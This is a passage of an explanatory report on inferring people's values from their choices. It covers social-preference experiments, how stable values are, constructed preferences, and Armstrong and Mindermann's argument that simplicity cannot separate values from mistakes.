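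Stanley and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated students who followed the seven-number function. When the students played enough games, the procedure ranked that function first out of the 526. But this mostly tests whether the procedure finds seven numbers when seven is correct. If the penalty for extra numbers were too light, the procedure could pass this test and still report seven numbers for people who have two.

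### When one motive stands in for another

Under the stricter count, the two best functions are only about 4 points apart, but they imply different values for the same students. The two-number function includes altruism but not concern about inequality, while the three-number function includes envy and guilt but not altruism.

This can happen because leaving a motive out of the model doesn't remove it from the behaviour. Suppose a woman is dividing £10 with a stranger and keeping the larger share. Each pound she hands over costs her £1, gives the stranger £1 and narrows the gap between them by £2. If she puts a weight of 1 on her own money, a on the stranger's and g on the gap, handing over a pound changes her reward by

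a + 2g − 1

Someone with a = 0.6 and g = 0 therefore behaves exactly like someone with a = 0 and g = 0.3. An observer whose model leaves out altruism will infer a dislike of inequality from a pure altruist's choices, and more data of the same kind will make the observer more confident in this mistake.

Mistaking altruism for a dislike of inequality matters when the stranger already has more. Suppose a woman has £4, a stranger has £6, and she can raise the stranger's share to £8 at no cost to herself. An altruist would do it, but an observer who thought she disliked inequality would expect her to refuse.

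A 2008 study of Dutch adults found a great deal of inequality aversion using a model that ruled out altruism. In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018) suggest that this assumption may explain the result. The sample may matter too, because their own participants were all students, and a study of 3,500 Germans using a more flexible method classed about two thirds of them as averse to inequality in both directions.

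Stanley and colleagues varied the payoffs so widely in order to separate these motives. Removing altruism from their winning function worsened its BIC by 442 points, and merging envy with guilt worsened it by 233. But without the exponents, no set of payoffs could separate all four weights. When a person is ahead, guilt adds to the weight on the other's payoff and takes the same amount off the weight on her own. When she is behind, envy does the reverse. The two people in this table therefore make each choice with the same probability in all 625 games:

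| Own payoff | Altruism | Guilt | Envy | Total weight on own and other's payoff when ahead | Total weights when behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.45 and 0.30 | 0.70 and 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.45 and 0.30 | 0.70 and 0.05 |

Stanley and colleagues recognise this problem for a single dislike of inequality. Splitting that dislike into envy and guilt doesn't solve the problem in a linear function, although they think the split is a solution, so the exponents in their winning function have to separate the weights. In simulations, the estimated weights correlated reasonably well with the true ones (0.86 for altruism, 0.71 for envy and 0.60 for guilt), but the simulated people followed the fitted function exactly. Another function, which treats payoffs as gains or losses relative to 3 points, better described 37 of the 73 real students.

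The same ambiguity affects their check on whether guilt outweighs envy. They compared a guilty agent with an envious one, both with linear reward functions, under many assumed levels of self-interest and altruism. The guilty agent fitted the students better when they assumed high self-interest and low altruism, and the envious agent fitted better when they assumed the opposite. We should expect this if guilt and envy can trade off against altruism. For example, their guilty agent with weights of 1 on its own payoff and 0 on the other person's is the same as their envious agent with weights of 0.5 on each.

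Their most striking estimates are therefore less reliable than they look. They report that, on average, people weight their own payoff about nine times as heavily as a stranger's, excluding people with negative weights. That average comes from only 30 students, and the ratio depends on how the model divides generosity between altruism and guilt. In the table above, the ratio is 14 to 1 for the first person and 4 to 1 for the second, although the two behave identically.

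A negative altruism weight is also only weak evidence of malice, though Stanley and colleagues are inclined to read it that way. Someone with an altruism weight of −0.1 and a guilt weight of 0.3 still puts a positive weight of 0.2 on the other player's payoff whenever she is ahead. The students received course credit rather than money and knew they might meet the same person again, so some may have been retaliating or just playing to win.

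### Whether people come in types

Bruhin and colleagues avoid separating altruism from guilt by estimating only the total weight the chooser puts on the other person's payoff, with one estimate for when she is ahead and another for when she is behind. They also estimate two numbers for any rise in this weight after a kind act and any fall after an unkind one. Students in Zurich made 117 choices between two divisions of real money, then faced the same choices again three months later.

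The researchers fitted a mixture model and let the data determine what the types were like. The amounts below are from the first session.

| Type | Share of students | Would pay to change the other's payoff by $1 when ahead | When behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | About 40% | 86 cents to raise it | 19 cents to raise it |
| Moderately altruistic | About 50% | 15 cents to raise it | 7 cents to raise it |
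| Averse to being behind | About 10% | No clear willingness to pay | 78 cents to lower it |

Bruhin and colleagues found no selfish type, although several earlier studies had classed around half of their participants as selfish. Their experiment offered more choices in which helping was very cheap. A moderate altruist might refuse to give up 50 cents so that someone else gains $1, but agree to give up 10 cents, and would look selfish in a study that offered only the first choice. The values an observer infers therefore depend partly on how much it costs people to act on them.

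Bruhin and colleagues chose the number of types using a criterion that measures how cleanly people are assigned to types, relative to the gain in fit. They avoided AIC and BIC because these can perform badly with mixture models. The model with two types did not identify the small group who dislike being behind. The model with four split the moderate altruists into two groups whose values were not stable between sessions.

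These three types predicted behaviour in new games almost as well as separate estimates for each person. In trust games, where a player decides whether to repay someone who has taken a risk on her, age, personality and similar facts explained 6% of the variation in behaviour. Adding predictions based on the types raised this to 35%, and adding the individual estimates as well raised it to 37%. The types require 12 preference parameters, compared with 640 for separate estimates of 160 people.

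This is a good reason to use a few types to make predictions, but it doesn't show that people fall into three natural groups. If a value were spread evenly across a population, dividing people into three equal groups and giving everyone their group's average would capture eight ninths of the variance. Individual estimates also contain a lot of noise, which averaging within groups removes. Bruhin and colleagues found considerable variation within each type. They could assign almost everyone to a type with near certainty, but with 117 choices, even a slightly better fit to one type can produce a probability close to one.

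Stanley and colleagues studied a different question, whether people represent the values of others as types or as points on a continuous range. Their 83 participants watched four computer-controlled characters make choices, then predicted what each would choose next. One character cared equally about both players, one cared only about itself, one wanted to gain while the other player lost, and one wanted to lose.

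A Bayesian observer model that let self-interest and altruism take any values on a fine grid predicted the participants' answers with a total negative log-likelihood of 5,811 (lower is better). The researchers also tried more than 15,000 models that allowed only a few types, including every set of three or four types from a coarser grid of 25 points. The best of these scored about 8,500. The first model did about as well when limited to the same 25 points, so its advantage didn't come from the finer grid.

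Participants seem to have considered a wider range of possibilities than a short list of types allows. This supports a broad prior as a description of how people judge others in this game, but it isn't evidence about whether real people's values fall into types, because the researchers programmed the characters. A model that started with the four correct characters in their correct proportions made very poor predictions of the participants' judgments, because the participants didn't have that information.

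Consumer purchases offer another way to count types, without assuming any particular reward function. Crawford and Pendakur (2013), in *How many types are there?*, took 500 observations of Danish households' purchases of different kinds of milk and sorted them into the smallest number of groups such that one utility function could explain all the purchases within each group. A single utility function could explain at most about two thirds of the households, but four or five were enough to explain all of them.

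Four or five is the smallest number of sets of tastes that avoids contradictions, so there may be many more. Two households' purchases contradict each other only if each could have afforded what the other bought, or if both belong to a longer loop of households in which each could have afforded what the next one bought. If one household has a much larger budget than the other, their tastes can differ completely without creating a contradiction. Mistakes can raise the count, because a household that makes one odd purchase may need its own set of tastes.

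### Stable tastes as a rule of method

There can be a reason to assume that values are stable even without evidence that they are. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people because this leads to better explanations. A change in taste can explain any behaviour after the fact, so an economist who accepts that explanation may stop looking for changes in prices, incomes or experience. Explanations based on those changes would be testable.

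Stigler and Becker give the example of a person who enjoys music more the more she listens to it. They suggest that her tastes stay the same and that listening builds a skill, so each further hour of music gives her more of the appreciation she always wanted. They treat habits, fashion and advertising in a similar way.

This is a stability prior that gives zero probability to a change in values. It works well when the observer can measure what did change, such as the hours a listener has spent on music or the time since a thirsty mouse last drank. But if the observer can't measure the listener's skill, he can adjust his estimate of it to fit whatever she does. The model is then as flexible as one in which values change, and that flexibility should lower its marginal likelihood.

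### Telling change from noise

In Bruhin and colleagues' study, the values of the three types were much the same after three months, and 76% of the students stayed in the same type. With groups of these sizes, about 42% would have stayed by chance. The small group who disliked being behind was the least stable, since only 57% of those assigned to it in the second session had been in it in the first. The researchers excluded 14 of the 174 students who attended both sessions, because their choices were so inconsistent, and this makes the remaining students look somewhat more stable than the whole sample.

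The 24% who moved may have changed their values, or the model may have misclassified them in one of the sessions. Political scientists have argued about the same problem for decades. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse examined the answers of American voters interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

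Converse noticed that when people were asked about leaving electric power and housing to private business, their answers four years apart matched about as closely as their answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the answers four years apart should have matched less closely. He concluded that a minority had firm opinions on this question, while the rest had no real attitude and answered more or less at random.

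A little algebra shows why the third interview is so useful. Suppose each answer reflects an attitude plus noise. Let r be the share of the variance in answers that comes from the attitude, and s the correlation between people's attitudes in one interview and the next. If the attitude drifts at a steady rate, then

- correlation between answers one interview apart = r × s
- correlation between answers two interviews apart = r × s²

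If both correlations are 0.4, then s = 1 and r = 0.4, so attitudes are perfectly stable and the answers are mostly noise. If the correlation falls from 0.4 to 0.2, then s = 0.5 and r = 0.8, so the answers are fairly accurate and attitudes are changing. With only two interviews, or two sessions of an experiment, the observer can't tell these cases apart.

Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder argued in *The Strength of Issues* (2008) that much of the instability in people's survey answers comes from the questions. A voter with a settled view of the government's role in the economy may still misread a question or be unsure how her view applies to it. When they averaged people's answers to many questions on the same broad issue, the averages were much more stable than single answers. Adding questions made the averages more stable, until they were nearly as stable as party loyalty.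 The averages also predicted votes much better than single answers did, which would be surprising if most voters had no real attitudes.

The size of the improvement is about what measurement error would produce. If the attitude accounts for 40% of the variance in one answer, and the noise in different answers is independent, it accounts for this share of the variance in an average of k answers:

0.4k / (1 + 0.4 × (k − 1))

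Even if attitudes never changed, the correlation between people's answers in two interviews would be only 0.40 for a single question, but 0.87 for the average of ten questions.

However, averaging would produce the same improvement in a population like the one Converse described. Suppose 40% of people have firm views that determine all their answers, and the other 60% choose between two answers at random each time. The correlation between interviews is again 0.40 for one question and 0.87 for the average of ten. The observer has to look at individuals to distinguish the two explanations. In Converse's population, 40% of people would take the same side on all ten questions in every interview, and most of the others would split their answers about evenly. If everyone has a real attitude and answers with some noise, there should be many more people in between.

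Averaging also removes opinions specific to one question. A voter may have a lasting view of government spending in general but no view about a particular power station. Her broad value would then be stable even though Converse was right about her answer on the power station.

Risk preference shows a similar gap between broad and narrow measures. Renato Frey and colleagues, in *Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits* (2017), gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking. Some asked people how willing they were to take risks, some asked how often they did risky things such as smoking, and others were laboratory tasks with money at stake. Six months later, 109 of the adults repeated the measures.

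Frey and colleagues found that people's self-reports about risk correlated only weakly with the risks they took in the laboratory. The self-reports yielded a general factor for risk preference, which extended to some real-life risky activities and was highly stable over six months. Risk-taking in one laboratory task was only weakly related even to risk-taking in the others, so a willingness to take risks inferred from one task would be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere.

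The behavioural measures were less reliable, which is a problem for an observer who has only behaviour to go on. One likely reason is that a person answering a general question about risk can draw on years of experience, while a laboratory task records a few decisions in one unusual setting. The result is therefore weaker evidence against inferring values from long records of ordinary behaviour than against inferring them from laboratory tasks, but it is a good reason not to assume that a value inferred in one task will carry over to the next.

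Studies of broader personal values also need to distinguish changes that people share from changes in how they compare with each other. Michele Vecchione and colleagues, in *Stability and Change of Basic Personal Values in Early Adulthood* (2016), followed 270 young Italians from age 20 to 28. Some values, such as security and tradition, became more important on average, but people tended to keep their position relative to their peers. A drift prior that gives each person independent random steps would miss this pattern. A better prior would combine a shared trend with smaller individual steps.

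### Preferences worked out on the spot

There can be measurement error only if there is a value to measure. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec questioned whether there is. They asked business students to write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, and to say whether they would buy each of several products at that price. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, knowing they might have to buy it.

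Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet nearly all of them offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines. In another experiment, the researchers played people an unpleasant noise and asked whether they would listen to it again for a certain sum. People who were asked about 50 cents later demanded more than those who were asked about 10 cents, but both groups consistently wanted more money to listen for longer.

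Psychologists call such preferences *constructed*, meaning that people work them out when asked instead of looking up an existing value. In these experiments, an irrelevant number influenced the first price people gave, and they then kept their later prices consistent with that first price. An observer who saw only the later prices could explain them very well with one fixed set of values, but would mispredict the same person's prices if that person started again on another day with a different number in mind.

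The size of the effect is in doubt. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), found weak or no effects of random numbers on the prices people gave for ordinary goods. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014) and found a much weaker effect than the original. A meta-analysis of 53 studies by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides, *Anchoring in Economics* (2021), found a moderate effect on average. So the prices people state are probably less arbitrary than the original keyboard results suggest, but an observer should still expect some influence from how the question was put. (Whether to count that influence as a mistake is a separate problem.)

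### Matching the prior to the kind of value

For goods that people rarely price, a sensible prior would separate their relative values from the overall level:

price offered for a good on a given day = level that day × lasting value of the good

An observer can expect a person's lasting values to change slowly, while allowing the overall amount she will pay to differ each time she starts afresh. The observer would then correctly predict that someone who prefers the keyboard to the trackball today will still prefer it next month, without assuming that she will still pay $56 for it. There is less reason to let the amount vary so freely for eggs that a shopper buys every week at a familiar price.

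A strong stability prior is most reasonable for broad concerns, such as general political outlook or willingness to take risks, when the observer has many different measures of them. It is much less reasonable for an answer to one unfamiliar question, where the observer should allow for a lot of noise and give some probability to the person having no settled value. Otherwise, the observer's model will attribute every answer to a settled value, because it includes no other explanation.

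An observer should allow reciprocity, the wish to repay kindness or punish unkindness, to vary more between situations than altruism. In Bruhin and colleagues' study, the average willingness to reward kindness was significantly lower in the second session, while the basic weights on other people's payoffs hardly changed. Their model also predicted that both groups of altruists would never punish, but they did punish people who had rejected an equal split to take more for themselves. People who disliked being behind often repaid trust when it cost them little, which the model did not predict either. Bruhin and colleagues suspect that kindness and unkindness were more obvious in these games. If so, an observer would need to know how a person interpreted the other player's action before concluding that her values had changed.

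A prior for few values is easier to defend when the aim is to predict behaviour in similar situations. Three types were nearly enough for the trust games, and a second reward function added little to the first in Stanley and colleagues' data. Giving each student her own best function improved the fit over chance, and a single function achieved 95% of that improvement, while two achieved 98%. But their four rules for deciding when to stop adding functions led to different totals of three, four, five and eight. An observer who wants to know why someone gives money away should keep altruism and dislike of inequality as separate possibilities, even when one of them is enough to fit the data, and look for choices in which they conflict.

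## Why simplicity alone cannot tell values from mistakes

A man on a diet always orders fruit when he chooses dessert a day ahead, but always takes cake when he chooses at the table. Most people would say that he wants to be healthy but is impatient. Suppose that, compared with fruit, cake gives him 4 units of pleasure and does 6 units of harm to his health the next day. Suppose also that he gives anything in the future half its proper weight. At the table, cake scores 4 − 3 = 1, so he eats it. A day ahead, the pleasure and the harm are both in the future, so cake scores 2 − 3 = −1, and he orders fruit. His values never change, and he goes wrong only at the table, where he accepts 6 units of harm for 4 units of pleasure.

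Impatience is only one of the explanations that fit:

| What he wants | How he acts on it | Where he goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Health, and to a lesser extent cake | Gives the future half its proper weight | At the table |
| Cake at the table, fruit a day ahead | Takes whatever he wants | Nowhere |
| Fruit at the table, cake a day ahead | Does the opposite of what he wants | Everywhere |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule: order fruit, eat cake | Nowhere |

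All four predict his behaviour perfectly, but someone who wanted to help him would need to know which was true. The inference methods described so far mostly avoid this problem by assuming a rule for how the agent acts on its values, usually softmax. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can learn without that assumption.

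Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle column of the table the *planner*. A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the agent's rationality, biases and errors. A planner and a reward function R are a *compatible pair* if p(R) is the policy that the agent actually follows. They suppose that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every state, to separate this problem from the ordinary shortage of data. The observer then only has to divide a known policy into a planner and a reward function.

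### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is to choose the planner that ignores its input and always returns the policy. They call this trivial, but it means that behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function.

In Bayesian terms, the observer needs the probability of the behaviour given the man's values, which is undefined until the observer assigns prior probabilities to planners. Using the softmax rule puts all the prior probability on one kind of planner. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be.

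The second result concerns *regret*, the reward a plan loses compared with the best available plan. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, proved a bound on regret for an agent that sees only a distorted version of the true reward, when the distortion could be anything. Armstrong and Mindermann replaced the unknown distortion with the unknown planner. For any plan the observer follows, there is a reward function that fits the behaviour and makes the plan's regret at least half of the worst possible regret.

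The proof compares each reward function R with its negative, −R. Suppose a plan earns G under R, where the best plan would earn M and the worst m. Under −R, the same plan earns −G and the best plan earns −m. The plan's regret is therefore M − G under R and G − m under −R. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. Now take the R for which M − m is largest, which makes M − m the worst possible regret. The observer can exclude neither this R nor −R, so any plan could have at least half the worst possible regret.

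Suppose a host decides on each of ten evenings whether to serve the man cake, and each slice is worth either 1 or −1 to the man. If the host serves cake five times, the man loses 5 units compared with the best plan, whether or not he wants cake. If the host serves it every time, the man loses nothing if he wants cake and 10 units if he doesn't. No plan guarantees a loss of less than 5 units.

This is a *no-free-lunch theorem*, a proof that no method does well on every possible problem. It covers only the worst case, so it would matter much less if the observer had a good reason to think the bad cases were improbable. A simplicity prior usually gives the observer that reason.

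### Why short descriptions do not help

Armstrong and Mindermann apply the description-length prior to whole pairs, so K is now the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward function. They show that three useless pairs, which they call degenerate, are always among the shortest. Start with the shortest compatible pair, whatever it is, and turn it into the pair that wants nothing:

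1. Run the planner on the reward function to get the policy.
2. Make a new planner that ignores its input and returns that policy.
3. Combine it with the reward function that is zero everywhere.

Each step adds only a short instruction to the program. The policy may be extremely complicated, but any compatible pair must contain enough information to produce it, so its complexity doesn't count against the degenerate pair in particular.

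The pair describing an agent that always does what it wants is almost as easy to build. Its reward function gives 1 to the action that the policy would choose and 0 to every other action, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Flipping the sign of the reward function and making the planner pick the action with the lowest immediate reward gives the pair for an agent that always does the opposite of what it wants.

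The proof depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if these conversions never add more than c bits, and they prove that in such a language all three degenerate pairs are at most c bits longer than the shortest compatible pair. They argue, but don't prove, that c is small in any sensible language, since picking the best action takes little more than a loop. Someone could design a language that gives the impatient dieter the code "0" and makes every other pair enormously long, but that would build the answer into the language.

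The pair in which the agent wants nothing does well on every preference this report has considered, because there are no values to count, to change over time or to differ between situations. A prior for few, stable and shared values is useful when the observer has fixed the planner, but if the planner can vary, the same prior ranks an agent with no values highest.

### Reversing both halves

Degenerate pairs are strange enough that an observer might simply ban them. It is harder to deal with the reverse of a sensible pair. Define the planner −p as the one that treats any reward function as if it were its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

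−p(−R) = p(R)

and if a pair is compatible with the behaviour, so is the pair with both halves reversed. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in a c-reasonable language, the two differ in length by at most c bits.

In the dieter's case, the reversed man dislikes cake by 4 units and gains 6 units from the harm to his health. He also gives the future half its proper weight, but he picks whichever option scores lower. At the table, cake scores −4 + 3 = −1 and fruit scores 0, so he eats the cake. A day ahead, cake scores −2 + 3 = 1, so he orders fruit. With proper weights, cake is worth 2 units more to him than fruit, so he was right to eat the cake and mistaken to order the fruit.

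This description is as short as the original. Both use the numbers 4, 6 and one half. This one has the minus sign on the cake instead of the harm, and "lower" instead of "higher". So simplicity gives the observer no reason to think the man's mistake is the cake rather than the fruit.

### The step without a proof

These proofs show that some bad explanations are about as short as the shortest one. They don't show that the reasonable explanation is longer, and Armstrong and Mindermann need this to conclude that a simplicity prior would actually prefer the bad ones. By "reasonable" they mean compatible with human judgements about rationality. They offer three arguments that such a pair is more complex:

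- A reasonable pair contains a great deal of numerical detail about biases. It must fix how much a random number shifts the price that a person will pay, for instance, and why the shift seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain almost none of this, because they imply either no mistakes or the same mistake at every step.
- People disagree about what counts as a mistake. Judgements vary between cultures, between people in one culture, and even for one person when the order of the questions changes. Choosing one reasonable pair therefore means settling many questions that the policy leaves open.
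- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple method of getting from behaviour to values for a very long time without finding one.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these arguments mostly qualitative and state the conclusion as a conjecture. Their first submission had a theorem here, which assumed that certain facts about the reasonable pair are complex even for someone who knows the policy. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer objected that the paper did not justify this strong assumption, then found the authors' explanation convincing and raised the score. The same reviewer saw little new in the no-free-lunch theorem, given what Everitt and colleagues had already proved, and considered the argument about simplicity the main contribution.

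### Would the argument also defeat physics?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, accepted that degenerate pairs have short descriptions but thought the case for the conjecture very weak. His main objection was that the same reasoning would imply that nobody could find the laws of physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, much as an observer explains behaviour by combining a planner with a reward function. They could instead suppose that the universe began empty and that the only law is a list of everything that happens, or they could put the whole list into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. Both pairs take only slightly longer to describe than the shortest one, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

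Kokotajlo also pointed out that the reasonable pair might be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. The degenerate pairs all contain the policy. If the shortest program for the policy runs the man's real planner on his real reward function, then the "fixed rule" explanation contains both plus some extra code, so it must be longer. Kokotajlo didn't believe this was true, but he argued that nothing in the paper rules it out. A reasonable pair can be very complex and still be the shortest program for the behaviour, because the behaviour is very complex too.

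This disagreement matters because it determines which pair the prior favours. If the real pair takes 1,000 bits and the fixed-rule pair takes 1,010, the prior favours the real pair by about 1,000 to 1. If the policy has a shorter program of its own, so that the real pair takes 1,100 bits and the fixed-rule pair takes 1,010, the prior favours the fixed-rule pair by about 10²⁷ to 1.

Armstrong agreed that the paper has much stronger formal support for the degenerate pairs than for the conjecture, but defended both. He argued that a program that produces the man's policy and a list of his mistakes has to be longer than one that produces only the policy, unless there is a simple way to work out the mistakes from the policy. Kokotajlo replied that this assumes the point in dispute, since the shortest program for the policy might already contain the mistakes. Armstrong answered that nobody has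 found a simple way to extract them, which is some evidence that none exists. The evidence is weak, because nobody has come close to finding the shortest program for a person's behaviour either.

Armstrong thought that the comparison with physics fails because physicists are trying to predict events. Simplicity may be enough to predict what the dieter will do, but once his behaviour is fully known, the observer still has to divide it into values and mistakes. A physicist has no equivalent task. Kokotajlo disagreed, because physicists also want to know what would have happened under different conditions. A law that only lists actual events implies that changing the initial conditions would have changed nothing. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepted that the argument probably applies to physics too, so that simplicity alone would not find laws that answer such questions. But he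 thought the argument was more likely to hold for preferences, because the physical world may in fact follow simple laws that work the same way from any starting conditions.

Kokotajlo is right that physics needs the division too, but physicists have much better evidence for it because they see the same laws act on many different starting conditions. A planner likewise determines what the man would do if he had other values, but the observer sees what it does with only one reward function, the man's own, which the observer never sees directly. Other people's behaviour would help only if the observer assumed that they shared the man's planner, and their reward functions are hidden as well.

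The sign-reversal argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. Armstrong pointed out that even if all the degenerate pairs were ruled out, a simplicity prior could not tell the reasonable pair from its reverse. Kokotajlo answered that this would make simplicity useless everywhere, because anyone can add two negations that cancel out to any theory. But such reversals are harmless in physics. If physicists swapped the labels on positive and negative electric charge, all their predictions would stay the same. Reversing the dieter's values does matter, because a host who had their sign wrong would keep serving him the wrong dessert.

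### What remains after excluding the worst pairs

Two bits of extra information would be enough to exclude the three degenerate pairs, so Armstrong was not very worried about them. But others, almost as bad, would take their place. For example, one might say that the dieter follows a fixed rule when he orders ahead and takes whatever he wants at the table. An observer can exclude this pair too, and then the next one, but Armstrong expected that by the end the observer would have specified the right pair by hand.

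Shah raised the same worry, arguing that if N pairs are about equally complex and only one is right, the chance that the right one is also the simplest is roughly 1 in N. Kokotajlo objected that similar complexity is not equal complexity, and that adding a pointless twist to a theory always makes it a little longer. Under a description-length prior, ten extra bits reduce a pair's weight by a factor of about 1,000. But if there are 1,000 twisted versions, each ten bits longer, together they have about as much weight as the original.

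Not all the alternatives are bizarre. A comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post by Armstrong, gives the example of a person who drinks coffee and has never tried heroin. One observer concludes that she doesn't really want the coffee and drinks it out of weakness. Another concludes that she really wants heroin and is making a mistake by avoiding it, since people who have tried it act as though they want it. Each conclusion fits her behaviour, given a suitable model of human irrationality.

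Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other ways of measuring complexity. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone doesn't help, because the pair in which the agent wants nothing has the simplest possible reward function. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone also fails, because "take whatever you want" is about as simple as a planner can be. Requiring the planner and reward function to be similarly complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures like the dieter who follows a rule when choosing a day ahead and his wishes at the table.

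A speed prior also penalises running time, but it doesn't rule out all of these pairs. The pair with the greedy planner is slow, because its planner has to run the policy once for every available action. The pair with zero reward, however, takes no longer to run than the policy itself, so it incurs no extra penalty. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the other two pairs can be nearly as fast if the planner can read the reward function's code and take a shortcut.

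Kokotajlo's hypothesis is plausible for some agents. A chess program consists of a search procedure and a scoring function, and its source code may well be close to the shortest description of how it plays. But a programmer could write the same program to maximise a score or to minimise its negative, so the sign of the scoring function has meaning only once someone has decided which part of the program is the planner.

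The hypothesis is much less likely to hold for people. Shah said he would be astonished if human behaviour came from people trying to maximise a reward function in their heads. Kokotajlo himself expected that the best theory of the brain would have many components and would not divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. Somebody would then have to decide which components an AI should respect as the person's values and which it should try to improve on. If Kokotajlo is right about the brain, the conjecture is probably true of people, but the observer would face this decision even if the conjecture were false.

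Skalse and Abate describe the paper's result more cautiously than its title does. They say that a method that learns the planner and the reward function together, with a bias towards joint simplicity, will always admit degenerate solutions. This has been proved, given a reasonable language. Simplicity can still be one consideration among several, for example when interpreting the behaviour of a man who gives to charity only while others are watching, but an observer can't rely on it to pick out the right planner and reward function.

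### Why more of the same data cannot help

A prior usually matters less as data accumulate. Under partial pooling, for example, enough of a shopper's own purchases can outweigh a strong expectation that she is like everyone else, because those purchases are more probable under some values than others. But compatible pairs all assign the same probability to everything the dieter might do, so no dinner changes the odds between them. An observer who starts out thinking impatience three times as likely as a simple love of cake will still think so after 10,000 dinners.

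Watching more meals helps the observer learn the policy. If the man refuses cake at breakfast, the observer can exclude every pair that predicted he would eat it. But every pair that predicted his refusal remains, including one in which he wants nothing, one in which he always does the opposite of what he wants, and the reverse of every remaining sensible pair.

Armstrong's post compares this to a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could change the odds between this theory and Einstein's. This is harmless in physics, because both theories give the right predictions, but an AI that maximised the wrong one of two reward functions that fit the same behaviour could do great damage.

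Observing the agent in new environments doesn't solve the problem either, although a sufficiently different environment can remove the ambiguity of potential shaping when the planner is known. Rawat and Rust give an extreme example of what such a test would catch. If an agent follows the softmax rule with β = 1, a reward function equal to the logarithm of each action's probability always reproduces its behaviour exactly. This reward function only records what the agent did, so it will usually make wrong predictions in a new environment. An observer who is sure of the softmax rule can then reject the reward function, but one who isn't sure can keep it and conclude that the planner works differently in the new environment.

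Asking the dieter what he wants does not solve the problem, because his answers are behaviour too. A man who always does the opposite of what he wants might also say the opposite, and a man who follows a fixed rule would say whatever the rule required. To believe the dieter, the observer has to assume that he is sincere and knows what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a premise a *normative assumption*, because it concerns what counts as a value or a mistake and no observation can supply it. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must already share many of these assumptions.

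### The same problem in economics

Economists have found a version of this problem even when they assume that people never make mistakes. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, point out that a person's well-being can depend on the options she had as well as the one she chose. Suppose an apple is worth 5 to a woman when it is her only option. When candy is also available, temptation reduces the apple's worth to 3, while the candy is worth 4. She takes the candy whenever she can, just like someone who simply prefers it, but she would be better off if nobody offered it to her.

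Letting her decide whether to have candy on offer doesn't settle the question. If she hates admitting that she can't resist it, she may keep it available every time someone asks, and still be better off if someone else removed it without asking her. Kőszegi and Rabin show more generally that any behaviour, combined with any claim about which situations make people better off, is consistent with perfect rationality. Unlimited data on her choices would not change this. Armstrong and Mindermann get their result by letting the planner vary. Kőszegi and Rabin keep the planner perfectly rational, but the observer still can't work out what is good for her because they let the reward function depend on the options available.

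An economist can always redescribe a mistake as a taste. A gambler who bets on tails after three heads may believe that tails is due, or may just enjoy betting on tails after three heads. Kőszegi and Rabin prefer the first explanation because it predicts in advance how he will bet in other settings, while the second requires a new taste for each setting. This is close to an argument from simplicity, and a good one, but it identifies his mistake only if we already assume that he would rather win than lose. Kőszegi and Rabin call such premises ancillary assumptions, and argue that with reasonable ones, people's choices can reveal both their preferences and their mistakes.

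## Assumptions that can separate values from mistakes

The dieter's friends easily decide that eating the cake is a mistake because they already assume a lot about what people want and how they go wrong. Researchers have tried to state such assumptions precisely enough for a machine to use. An observer can assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants, that it has certain known biases, that it makes the same mistakes as on tasks where its goal is known, or that its values are located somewhere in its internal workings. Each assumption rules out some explanations that fit the behaviour, but can mislead the observer if it is false.

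### Requiring that the behaviour serve the goal

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposes giving a utility function U more weight when the agent is unusually successful at it. The comparison is with policies picked at random:

P(U) is proportional to 2^−K(U) / P(a random policy does at least as well by U)

The numerator is the description-length prior, and the denominator is small when few policies would score as well on U as the agent's own.

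In an example from *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* (Soto, 2022), Alice picks an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket. Suppose that each time she can choose from 16 kinds of fruit and vegetables, four of them red, and that a random policy picks every kind equally often. Naming one of 16 kinds takes four bits, but the other description lengths in the table are invented.

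| Goal | Bits to describe | Random policies that do at least as well | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | All | 1/2 |
| Pick red things | 5 | 1 in 256 | 8 |
| Avoid red things | 5 | All | 1/32 |
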